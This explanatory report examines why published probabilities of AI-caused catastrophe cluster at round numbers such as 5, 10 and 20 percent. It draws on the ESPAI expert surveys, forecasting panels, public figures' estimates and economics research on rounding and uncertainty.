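# Round-number heaping in stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

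## What does it mean for probabilities of AI catastrophe to heap at round numbers?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates are mostly round numbers. People say 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and seldom 7 or 13. Statisticians call this clustering of answers on a few values heaping, and they knew it from surveys on other subjects long before anyone asked about AI.

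Heaping matters because readers compare these numbers, such as one person's 10 percent with another's 20, or this year's survey with the last one. If "10 percent" can mean 8 percent, 14 percent, or "no idea, but it worries me", these comparisons may reflect habits of speech as well as beliefs.

### What a probability of a one-off event is

According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, someone who puts their P(doom) at 20 percent is reporting a degree of belief, not the share of similar cases in which doom came about. They are as confident of a catastrophe as they would be of drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. The number cannot be a frequency because advanced AI will either cause a catastrophe or not, and nobody can rerun history to count the cases.

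The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five concepts called "probability" that share the same mathematics. Its examples range from a hunch about a football match to the physical chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. P(doom) is like the hunch, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on, as there is of past football matches.

When a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gives a ceasefire a 17 percent chance, the number is useful. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that this is because the same person has said 17 percent about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17 percent of them happened. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways a forecaster might persuade a sceptic: induction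 from similar past events, deduction, and subjective judgement. Induction fails because there is no reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to count. One can reject the essay's conclusion about policy, since a guess may still be the best thing a government has, and still accept that no outside record supports choosing 8 percent over 10, which is easier to say.

A belief can be a range rather than a single number. An issue brief from CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three sides you saw has a star. If the question is how much the evidence supports, 1/6 is reasonable, because you know of only one star on six sides. If the question is how much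 the evidence allows, 4/6 is reasonable, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists only because you haven't seen those three sides, and seeing one more would shrink it.

A belief that is a range, say 2 to 15 percent with no favourite value inside it, is an imprecise probability. Most economic research assumes that people hold precise ones. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) warn against inferring precise beliefs from precise answers, since people tend to reply in whatever format the question uses. That format often gives them no way to express ignorance. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI systems have experiences, respondents read a list in which 0 percent means certainly not, 100 percent means certainly, and 50 percent means equally likely as unlikely, with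 no entry for "I don't know".

### Where the figures come from, and which event each is about

The best-known figures come from public remarks by named people, who chose their own wording and often the event they were estimating. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sets this beside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and Nobel laureate, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives figures of around 20 percent for Elon Musk and 99.99 percent for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI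 Labs, said only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Surveys put the same wording to many people. The main example for this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports its 2023 round. Respondents answer ESPAI's extinction questions by typing in a number, so heaping is visible in a way it wouldn't be if they chose from a list of ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard with a question based on ESPAI's but with ranges to choose from, so nobody can tell whether a respondent who picked "40–60%" had 50 or 43 in mind.

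Members of forecasting panels do more work. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Rose Hadshar describes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 superforecasters and experts refined their estimates from June to October, argued in teams and wrote out their reasons. Some questions ran as far as 2100, too late to pay winners based on the outcomes, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the wave of May and June 2026.

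All of these people give probabilities of "AI catastrophe" in some sense, but the events differ a good deal.

| Where | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's remark | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| ESPAI, general version | future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | none |
| ESPAI, control version | the same outcome, from human inability to control advanced AI | none |
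| ESPAI, dated version | the same outcome, from future AI advances | within 100 years |
| ESPAI, overall impact | a long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | supposing that high-level machine intelligence exists |
| Tournament, catastrophe | AI causes more than 10% of humans to die within five years | by 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
| Tournament, extinction | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | by 2030, 2050 or 2100 |
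| LEAP | AI causes more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by its end | by 2030, 2050 or 2100, with slow or rapid AI progress |

A person who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but leave a few hundred thousand survivors could answer close to 100 percent to the LEAP question and close to 0 to a question about extinction. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the concept is broader than extinction because people who analyse these risks worry at least equally about similarly bad outcomes that leave humans alive. ESPAI's "disempowerment" includes some of those outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120, and Hadshar notes that Ord's estimates are not directly comparable with the tournament's.

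Even for one speaker, the event can change from report to report. On a single day in September 2026, Axios published two articles that mention Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In one, he gives a 10 to 25 percent chance of a "catastrophic outcome". In the other, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he gives a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Many disasters short of extinction would fit either phrase. Anyone who quotes a figure therefore has to include the event and any deadline or condition.

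### Eleven invented answers

Suppose eleven people each have an underlying belief about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, meaning the probability, or range of probabilities, that they would give without rounding. Now suppose all eleven answer with the nearest number on a menu of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent.

| Person | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
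| Underlying belief (%) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 41 |
| Answer (%) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Each person has rounded, which Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, define as reporting one value whenever a number lies in an interval. With this menu, an answer of 10 stands for anything between 7.5 and 15, and an answer of 20 for anything between 15 and 35. The intervals depend on how a person rounds. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) gives the simple example of someone who rounds to the nearest 5 percent, whose "5 percent" covers everything from 2.5 to 7.5.

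Heaping is the overall pattern in the bottom row, where eleven different beliefs have become only five different answers, and four of those beliefs have become 10. The values where answers cluster, here the five on the menu, are called focal numbers. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) uses the word heaping for reports of how often something happened, when people misremember or round to a nearby multiple of 5 or 10. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, use it for answers on a percentage scale, which is the relevant sense here.

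The table's median and mean will come up again. The median is the middle value when the values are in order, which is the sixth of eleven here. It is 8 percent for the beliefs and 10 percent for the answers. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, which is 121/11, or 11 percent, for the beliefs and 123/11, or about 11.2 percent, for the answers. The mean barely changed, partly by luck, because the nine points that K added equal the total that H, I and J took off.

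An analyst sees only the answers in the bottom row. Four people who had thought hard and arrived at exactly 10 would produce the same four 10s as F, G, H and I. Heaping therefore has to be defined in terms of beliefs, as a piling up of answers on round values *beyond* what the underlying beliefs would produce. Some people may also have no single belief to enter in the middle row. If F's belief were a range from 2 to 15 percent, F could equally well answer 5 or 10.

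### Three readings of a round number

F's choice of a round number, 10 percent, may be a sign that F is unsure. Axios interprets AI researchers' estimates this way, writing that among them a 10 percent P(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Hinton, who has given 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

F may instead be using a number where other people would use a phrase, to mean that the risk is small but not negligible. In that case, F never considered the choice between 8 and 12. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" is easy to read this way, because it gives only a lower bound. Harford observes that people make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation as well as for accuracy. This makes the possibility worth taking seriously, because a number used for the first three purposes need only give the right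 impression.

Or the figure is a considered judgement, and F weighed the matter and came out at 10, or near enough. Some estimates in this field do have visible working. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as Hadshar sets out, multiplied four probabilities, each on the supposition that the earlier steps hold: 65 percent that AI systems of the relevant kind become feasible by 2070, 80 percent that people have strong incentives to build them, 40 percent that safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive, and 65 percent that some of them seek power in ways that do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. The product is 13.5 percent. Someone who did this sum and then said "about 10" would be giving a considered judgement in a coarse form. (The inputs are all multiples of 5, so the working does not get rid of round numbers. It moves them back a step.)

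One answer can fit more than one of these readings. After weeks of thought, F might still be unsure, with a range from 2 to 15 percent, and settle on 10 because it conveys about the right degree of alarm, "small but not negligible". Hinton seems to combine at least two of the readings when he says that 10 percent is "not unreasonable" though nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

The most direct way to tell these readings apart is to ask. In a study of older Americans' beliefs about their risk of dementia, Giustinelli and colleagues followed each percentage with a question about whether it was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could then give an exact number or a range. If F were asked the same questions, a wide range would support the reading that F is unsure. An exact 8 or 10 would point to a precise belief, but not to how much thought went into it. In *Uncertainty and Rounding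 in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked German households that had given round probabilities for future inflation to choose their main reason from a list. The reasons included being uncertain, wanting to simplify, and actually expecting the round values. Neither study offered the answer "I meant that it is small but not negligible", so that reading needs another kind of evidence.

A researcher could get some evidence of whether a person's 10% is a considered probability or a stand-in for a phrase by changing the event in the question. A considered probability should usually fall when the question narrows from extinction or disempowerment to extinction alone, or from a century to a decade. A 10% that stands in for a phrase may well stay the same, since the same phrase can describe both risks. An unsure person might also keep answering 10%, so the researcher would want to ask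 follow-up questions as well.

Manski and Molinari proposed also using a person's answers to many other questions to infer how coarsely they round. If someone elsewhere gives answers like 3, 12 and 37 percent, their "10 percent" probably means something close to 10. If they only ever use multiples of ten, it could mean anything from 5 to 15. Public remarks rarely come with these other answers. Journalists usually quote Musk's 20 percent without a follow-up question or any other answers from him, so any of the three readings could be true of it.

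## How strongly do the published figures cluster?

Probabilities of AI catastrophe cluster heavily when people type in their own numbers. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, one respondent in five put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more but below 10, and most of them probably typed exactly 5. The evidence for other groups is less complete because organisations usually publish a median and a mean, which don't show how many people gave a particular answer.

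### How ESPAI asks about extinction

AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They were still unpublished in mid-2026, so the latest available answers are from 2023.

That year the team emailed everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI venues (five conferences and one journal). It had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. The invitation offered $50 and did not mention risk. Most respondents know a great deal about AI but have spent little time on this question. Only 10.3 percent said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them only a little, or very little, gave a median extinction probability of 5 percent, the same as the whole group.

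Respondents were asked about the subject twice. In one question, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then filled in five blanks to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

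The other question asked for a single probability, that of extinction or similar disempowerment. Each respondent received one of three versions at random. About half got the general version, a quarter the version about loss of control, and a quarter the version with a 100-year limit. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the following results from 2023.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers | Gave 10% or more |
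|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | not given | 38% |
| Extinction, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Extinction, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| Extinction, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

The 2024 preprint describes the extinction shares in the last column in one place as people who gave "greater than 10%" and in another as people who gave 10 percent or higher. If hardly anyone had answered exactly 10, the two shares would be nearly the same, but with a heap at 10 they could be far apart. For the loss-of-control version, the column must include people who answered exactly 10, because the median is 10 and would be higher if 51 percent had answered more than 10.

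### The size of one heap

The direct way to measure heaping is to count how many people answered exactly 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. Anyone can do this for ESPAI, because the team has deposited the anonymised answers with the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the address. The main results are mostly averages and the shares of people above some threshold, but two of those shares are enough to work out the size of one heap.

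On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent and 37.8 percent gave at least 10, so 20.0 percent, or about 540 people, answered from 5 to just under 10. One in ten gave at least 25 percent.

| Probability given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42.2% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20.0% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
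| 25% or more | about 10% |

How many of the 20 percent answered exactly 5? Presumably most, since 6, 7, 8 and 9 are unusual answers to a question like this. The median gives a floor that doesn't depend on that presumption. Line up all the respondents from the lowest answer to the highest. The first 42.2 percent of the line answered below 5. The person at the 50 percent mark answered 5, because that is the median. Everyone standing between those two points must therefore have answered 5 as well, which makes at least 7.8 percent of the sample, or about 210 people. (This takes the published median to be exactly 5 and not, say, 5.2 rounded down.)

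So between 7.8 and 20 percent of all respondents answered 5. If the people in that band had spread themselves evenly over 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, each number would have got 4 percent, just over half the lower bound. Beliefs may well thin out between 5 and 9, which would put somewhat more than 4 percent at 5 without any rounding, so the lower bound alone isn't strong evidence of heaping. A true figure near the top of the range would be very hard to explain without it.

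The question inflates the heap of round numbers by requiring the five answers to sum to 100. If four of them are multiples of 5, the fifth must be too. Someone who wants to put 7 percent on the worst outcome must therefore give another answer that isn't a multiple of 5, such as 23 percent for "on balance good". It is easier to write 5 and 25, so some of the people who wrote 5 may have had 7 in mind and rounded it to make the sum come out.

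The three extinction questions have no such constraint, and their answers look just as round. Their medians are 5, 10 and 5, and the widths in the table suggest that the quartiles are round too. Each width is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A width of 19 points around a median of 5 fits quartiles of 1 and 20, a width of 29 fits 1 and 30, and 19.9 fits 0.1 and 20. Other pairs, such as 2 and 21, would give the same widths, but they require an unusual answer to fall exactly at a quartile. The 2022 round produced the same medians and the same widths of 19 and 29 with only 149 people answering the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version, which would be quite a coincidence if the answers were spread smoothly.

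Less is known about the other focal numbers. In the survey, 64 percent of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36 percent can have given the bad one zero. In the FAQ, Grace assumes that there are plenty of answers at 0 and 1 and writes that many of them might be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent. Grace (2023) reports in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that 9 percent of respondents in 2022 put at least 50 percent on the extremely bad outcome, up from 3 percent in 2016, but this doesn't show how many chose exactly 50.

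The analysts created a few of the round answers. When a respondent typed something like "<20", the analysts changed it to 20, which turned an upper limit into a round-number estimate. There is no reason to think this happened often, but a 20 in the file may not be the respondent's own estimate.

### The same habit on other questions

ESPAI respondents also gave probabilities for events unrelated to catastrophe, and the raw answers to those questions are easier to see. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human tasks or all human jobs. Half the respondents typed in the probability that this will happen within 10, 20, and 40 or 50 years. For each of these six questions, Adamczewski lists the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile answers.

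Sixteen of those eighteen numbers are multiples of 5, and the exceptions are 2 and 4. Five of the sixteen are zeros, which might be excluded because a person can be quite sure that something won't happen within ten years. Without the zeros, eleven of the remaining thirteen are multiples of 5. If people had used all the whole percentages equally, about one in five answers would be a multiple of 5. The six means are 6.02, 12.30, 24.66, 18.3, 34.7 and 54.6, none of which is a multiple of 5. Averaging hides the heaping, so a report that gives only means can make heavily clustered answers look smoothly distributed.

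The other half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and supplied the number of years. The questionnaire set these round percentages, so they are not evidence of how people round. The years respondents supplied also look rounded, with median answers of 40, 70 and 100 for full automation of labour. A reader who sees "a 10 percent chance by 2027" in a news story about AI forecasts should check which of the two numbers the respondent chose.

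ESPAI also shows heaping in a question that asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort. The survey team found many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than it expected and suspected that people had misunderstood the question. A confusing question, as well as rounding, can therefore produce a cluster of identical answers.

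### The American public

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, polled US adults online on 2 and 3 June 2023, asking them for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It based its results on 2,407 people. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median about 15 percent and the mean 26 percent. About 13 percent of people would answer absolutely zero.

All four figures are estimates from statistical models. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and such people are not typical Americans. Rethink Priorities therefore modelled how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and used the result to estimate what the whole adult population would say. The 13 percent at zero comes from a separate model, with a margin of 11.1 to 14.6 percent. This is a sensible way to learn about the public,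 but it blurs the detail that matters for heaping. "About 1 percent" marks the most likely region of the scale, and it could mean that many people answered exactly 1 or that their answers were spread between 0.5 and 2.

The poll does show that the answers are lopsided. The most common answer is about 1, half the population would say 15 or more, and a minority with very high answers pulls the mean up to 26. Someone could use the same poll to report that Americans see a tiny, moderate or large risk. Rethink Priorities itself warned that a single summary figure could mislead, and recommended showing the whole distribution.

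### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021, 44 of roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar places gave two probabilities in a survey whose individual answers are public. The first was the chance that the future turns out drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was the chance of the same loss because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The medians were 20 and 30 percent, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent.

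Nineteen respondents added comments that were published next to their numbers. They gave 38 probabilities, of which 26, or about two thirds, are multiples of 5. If the probabilities were spread evenly over whole percentages, about one fifth would be. The other twelve probabilities are 1.9, 2, 12, 26, 48, 56, 63, 66, 68, 73, 96 and 98.

Seven respondents gave all twelve of these unrounded numbers, and five of the seven gave one both times (68 and 63, for example, or 48 and 56). The other twelve commenters used only multiples of 5. So precision looks like a habit of particular people, and Manski and Molinari's method of judging one answer by a person's other answers relies on such habits. The sample is tiny, though, and people who bother to write a comment may also choose their numbers more carefully.

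Nine of the full 44 respondents also gave exactly the same pair of answers as someone else. Three said 10 and 10, two said 10 and 15, two said 20 and 40, and two said 25 and 30. One respondent gave ranges instead of single figures, 10 to 50 percent for the first question and 10 to 90 percent for the second.

A more recent survey, conducted in February 2026, polled a similar group. The 59 respondents, leaders and researchers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities who were attending one summit, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. The median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. More people answered in the twenties than in any other band of ten, and nine answered 70 or above.

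Most people at the summit had already decided that these risks were worth devoting their careers to, so their estimates don't show what experts in general believe. They are useful for studying heaping because they fall in a different part of the scale. Five percent, a popular answer among conference authors, was the lowest answer anyone at the summit gave. People choose a focal number near what they already believe, so a much more worried group will use other round numbers, such as 25 or 50.

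### Medians that are not round

Some published figures look like counterexamples. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median among the 15 general experts on existential risk was 4.75 percent. In the mid-2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, and the public's figure was 35 percent. Although 70 and 35 are fairly round, people don't usually give numbers like 62 or 0.38.

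A panel's median can be a non-round number even when almost everyone on the panel gave a round one, so these medians don't show that the panelists avoid round numbers. With an odd number of answers, the median is one person's answer. If 50 people say 50 percent, 50 say 70 percent and one says 62 percent, the median is 62 percent, although the other 100 people all gave multiples of ten.

With an even number of answers, nobody need have given the median at all, because the usual rule is to take the point halfway between the two middle answers. The tournament had 88 superforecasters. If the 44th answer in line was 0.25 percent and the 45th was 0.5, the median would be 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. In the same way, 60 and 65 have a midpoint of 62.5, and some statistical software rounds that to 62. Nobody has shown that the published medians arose like this. The point is only that two people giving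 perfectly ordinary answers would be enough. (The 4.75 is more telling. If all 15 experts answered and the organisers took a plain median, one of them must have said 4.75.)

Calculation can also turn round numbers into non-round ones. For each person on the 2026 panel, the institute divided the probability of an AI catastrophe this century by the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid AI progress, the median expert's ratio was 67 percent. Anyone who had answered 10 percent for an AI catastrophe and 15 percent for a catastrophe from any cause would have that ratio.

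The same wave of the panel offers a better comparison, because it put several questions to the same people. Asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, given rapid progress, the experts had medians of 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Given slow progress, the medians were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. So a panel that produced a 62 on one question produced a 1, a 5 and a 10 on another. (The 0.08 could be a midpoint too, between 0.05 and 0.1.)

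A single median, round or not, is weak evidence because it depends on the one or two people in the middle. The case for heaping in ESPAI is stronger because it rests on many points in the distributions of answers: medians, 25th and 75th percentiles, and sixteen of the eighteen percentiles in the timing questions.

### Figures from named people

Most of the numbers a newspaper reader will see come from public figures, and these can be tallied too, though only roughly. The table below covers eight people, five of whom appeared earlier in this report. The figures for the other three, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, come from Rethink Priorities, which took them from a list by the blogger Scott Alexander. A range counts as its two endpoints, and "above 10" counts as 10.

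| Person | Figure as reported | Numbers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 2 |
| Will MacAskill | 3% | 3 |
| Evan Hubinger | above 10% | 10 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% | 10, 20 |
| Dario Amodei | 10 to 25% | 10, 25 |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | 20 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 90% | 90 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | 99.99 |

Three of the ten numbers are 10 and two are 20, so half fall on two values. Seven of the ten are multiples of 5.

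This sample is small and not random. Hubinger wrote his figure in September 2026, but the others come from articles and lists that repeat statements possibly made years before, and the speakers may have changed their minds since. The figures also refer to different events, from the death of all humans to Amodei's "catastrophic outcome". Journalists are also more likely to repeat a startling figure such as 99.99 than a hedged one such as "somewhere around 7, I suppose".

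The count also depends on what one calls round. Aaronson's 2 and MacAskill's 3 fail if round means a multiple of 5. But a step of 5 is large near the bottom of the scale, and someone who believes 2 percent has little reason to round it to 0 or 5. Another test is whether a number has only one nonzero digit, as 2, 3, 20 and 90 do. Eight of the ten numbers pass that test, all except Amodei's 25 and Yampolskiy's 99.99.

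## Does a round number show that the person is unsure?

A round number such as "10 percent" is only weak evidence that the person is unsure. Unsure people round more, and experiments suggest that uncertainty causes some of the rounding. But most people round most of the probabilities they give, including people who know exactly what they think. The evidence comes from economics and linguistics, mostly from questions about inflation, recessions and dementia.

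### Why people round

Manski and Molinari suggested in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* that people may round either to simplify communication or to convey ambiguity. Clements (2021) explains the difference in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*. Someone who is simplifying could give a finer number if pressed, while someone who is conveying ambiguity feels unable to assign a precise probability.

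People also round to save effort. They give an answer that is good enough because a better one would take more work than it seems worth, which researchers call satisficing. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2023), in *Dissecting Heaping in Response Data*, a preliminary draft, give the example of the number of seconds in a year. Nothing about that number is uncertain (it is 31,536,000), yet many people would say "about 30 million" to avoid the multiplication. The draft starts from a formula that Krosnick proposed in 1991:

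chance of a good-enough answer = difficulty / (motivation × ability)

It then splits difficulty into two parts, the complexity of the task and the person's uncertainty about the answer. Nobody measures these quantities on a common scale, so the formula is only a rough description. It does show why the reasons for rounding are hard to separate, since a complicated question and an unsure respondent both make rounding more likely.

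Any of the three reasons could explain why F, the invented respondent, answered 10 percent. F may believe the probability is 8 percent and find 10 easier to say. F may think it is somewhere between 2 and 15 percent and have no way to narrow the range. Or F may have been able to reach a better number by breaking the problem into steps, as Carlsmith did, but not bothered.

### Unsure of the event, or unsure of the number?

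A probability of 10 percent expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen. Reading the round number as a sign of doubt adds a second claim, that the speaker is also unsure whether 10 percent is the right figure. A person can have the first kind of uncertainty without the second. Someone about to roll a die, for example, is unsure whether a six will come up but quite sure that the chance is one in six.

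This distinction hardly matters for a quantity such as next year's inflation rate, because if you don't know what inflation will be, you don't know which number to give. But you can be unsure whether an event will happen and still be sure what probability to give it, so a study that measures one kind of doubt has not measured the other. Several of the studies below asked for probabilities but measured doubt about the event.

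### Making people less sure

If unsure people round more, that could be because people who are often unsure also tend to like round numbers. In *Uncertainty causes rounding*, Ruud, Schunk and Winter (2013) avoided this problem by controlling the uncertainty themselves, varying the difficulty of a colour-detection task. Subjects' answers heaped more at round numbers when the task was harder. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the answers and estimated that the added uncertainty widened the spread of each subject's beliefs, which led to more rounding.

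A harder colour task also takes more work, so a subject who was only saving effort would round more too. McMahon and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by reanalysing an experiment in which 584 people made 17,328 forecasting decisions about inflation in a simulated economy. In each period, subjects forecast inflation for the next two periods in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and gave a range around each forecast. The experimenters paid them for accurate forecasts and for narrow ranges that contained the result.

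About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10, compared with the tenth expected if subjects had used all whole numbers equally. Subjects were less sure when their forecasts were coarser, as these figures for the next period show. Each row leaves out forecasts that belong in a lower row.

| Forecast, in basis points | Share of forecasts | Average stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Not a multiple of 10 | 52% | 19.7 |
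| Multiple of 10 | 17% | 23.1 |
| Multiple of 20 | 16% | 27.2 |
| Multiple of 50 | 15% | 31.4 |

To test for causation, McMahon and colleagues compared groups that received different help from a simulated central bank. Some subjects saw the bank's forecast, which made the task easier because they could copy it. Compared with subjects who got no help, they were 8.7 percentage points less likely to round their forecast for the next period and 13 points less likely to round their forecast for the period after that. Most of that difference remained after adjusting for each person's stated uncertainty, so complexity affects rounding separately from uncertainty.

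Other subjects saw the same forecast with an indication of how uncertain the bank was. This made them less sure of their own forecasts, and according to the analysis, the extra uncertainty led to more rounding at both horizons. The comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty only if the added information affected rounding in no other way, which is debatable because a forecast with a band around it also takes more work to interpret. Still, together with the colour experiment, this is decent evidence that uncertainty is one cause of rounding.

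A round number doesn't reliably identify an unsure person. In another experiment that the draft covers, with 1,808 Americans recruited online, people who forecast inflation as a whole percentage had an average stated uncertainty of 152 basis points, compared with 121 for people who didn't round. The gap is real, but individuals within each group differed by more than that, so many rounders were surer than many non-rounders.

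There is also evidence that people simply like round numbers. McMahon and colleagues cite a 2017 laboratory study by Khaw and co-authors, in which subjects estimated the probability of an event with two possible outcomes. The subjects preferred to report round probabilities even when this took extra effort, which neither uncertainty nor laziness explains very well.

### What people say when asked why they rounded

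The Bundesbank survey that asked German households for their main reason gives uncertainty a small role. Households had to divide 100 percent among preset ranges for inflation over the next twelve months, and 92 percent of them used only multiples of 5. Just 1 percent used none. Dovern and Glas report the reasons that 2,174 households then chose from the list:

- 41 percent said the round values were their actual expectations.
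- 24 percent wanted to simplify the answer.
- 14 percent were uncertain about the answer.
- 7 percent wanted to save time.

The remaining 14 percent were unfamiliar with inflation or probability, would have preferred not to answer, or had some other reason. The most common reply was, in effect, that the respondent had not rounded.

More households were probably unsure than the 14 percent that named uncertainty. Each household could choose only one reason, so someone who was both uncertain and keen to keep things simple had to leave one out. Someone with a vague expectation could also easily tick "The rounded values reflect my actual expectations." And people don't always know why they just did something.

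Dovern and Glas compared households' stated reasons for rounding with a measure of their uncertainty, the spread of inflation rates to which each household gave some probability. In the whole sample, households that rounded more had a wider spread. But households that said they rounded because they were uncertain had no wider a spread than others that rounded. The Bundesbank's summary of the paper concludes that researchers should be cautious about treating rounded probabilities as a sign of uncertainty.

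That caution is right, but the check is less damaging than it looks because the spread measures doubt about inflation. A household might be unsure whether to put 30 or 40 percent on one of the ranges, and this doubt about the probabilities needn't widen the spread. Quite possibly, the 14 percent were right about themselves and the measure couldn't detect it.

### People who forecast for a living

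Professional forecasters are a tougher test because they know the subject and see the results within months. Clements studied 127 who took part in a quarterly American survey between 1981 and 2019. They hardly rounded their forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Multiples of half a percentage point made up 17 to 19 percent of these forecasts, about the share expected by chance among numbers with one decimal place.

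The same people rounded their probabilities heavily. When the survey asked for the chance that the economy would shrink in the current quarter, 85 percent of the answers were multiples of 5 and more than half were multiples of 10. Something about the percentage scale itself seems to lead people to give round answers. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since forecasters who can tell 2.3 percent inflation from 2.5 presumably have some idea about a recession that may already have begun.

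Clements then tested whether rounding was linked to uncertainty, which he measured by the spread of each person's forecasts for economic growth. Forecasters who used more multiples of 10 were no more uncertain than the rest, once he stopped counting 0, which is often meant exactly, as a rounded answer. He also followed individuals over time, and only a handful rounded more when they were more uncertain, about as many as expected by chance.

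Some of his results do suggest that round numbers reflect uncertainty. Forecasters who used more multiples of 5 for the current quarter were somewhat more uncertain. With zeros left out, the share of multiples of 5 rises from 64 percent for the current quarter to 83 percent for a year ahead, when forecasters know less. That rise could also occur because forecasts for the current quarter are often close to 0, where people tend to use finer numbers anyway.

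Clements also fitted a model with two groups of forecasters, one that rounds and one that doesn't, and the group that rounds had more widely scattered answers. But he had to pool forty years of answers to do this, so the scatter may reflect differences between forecasters and between good and bad years more than how unsure each forecaster was.

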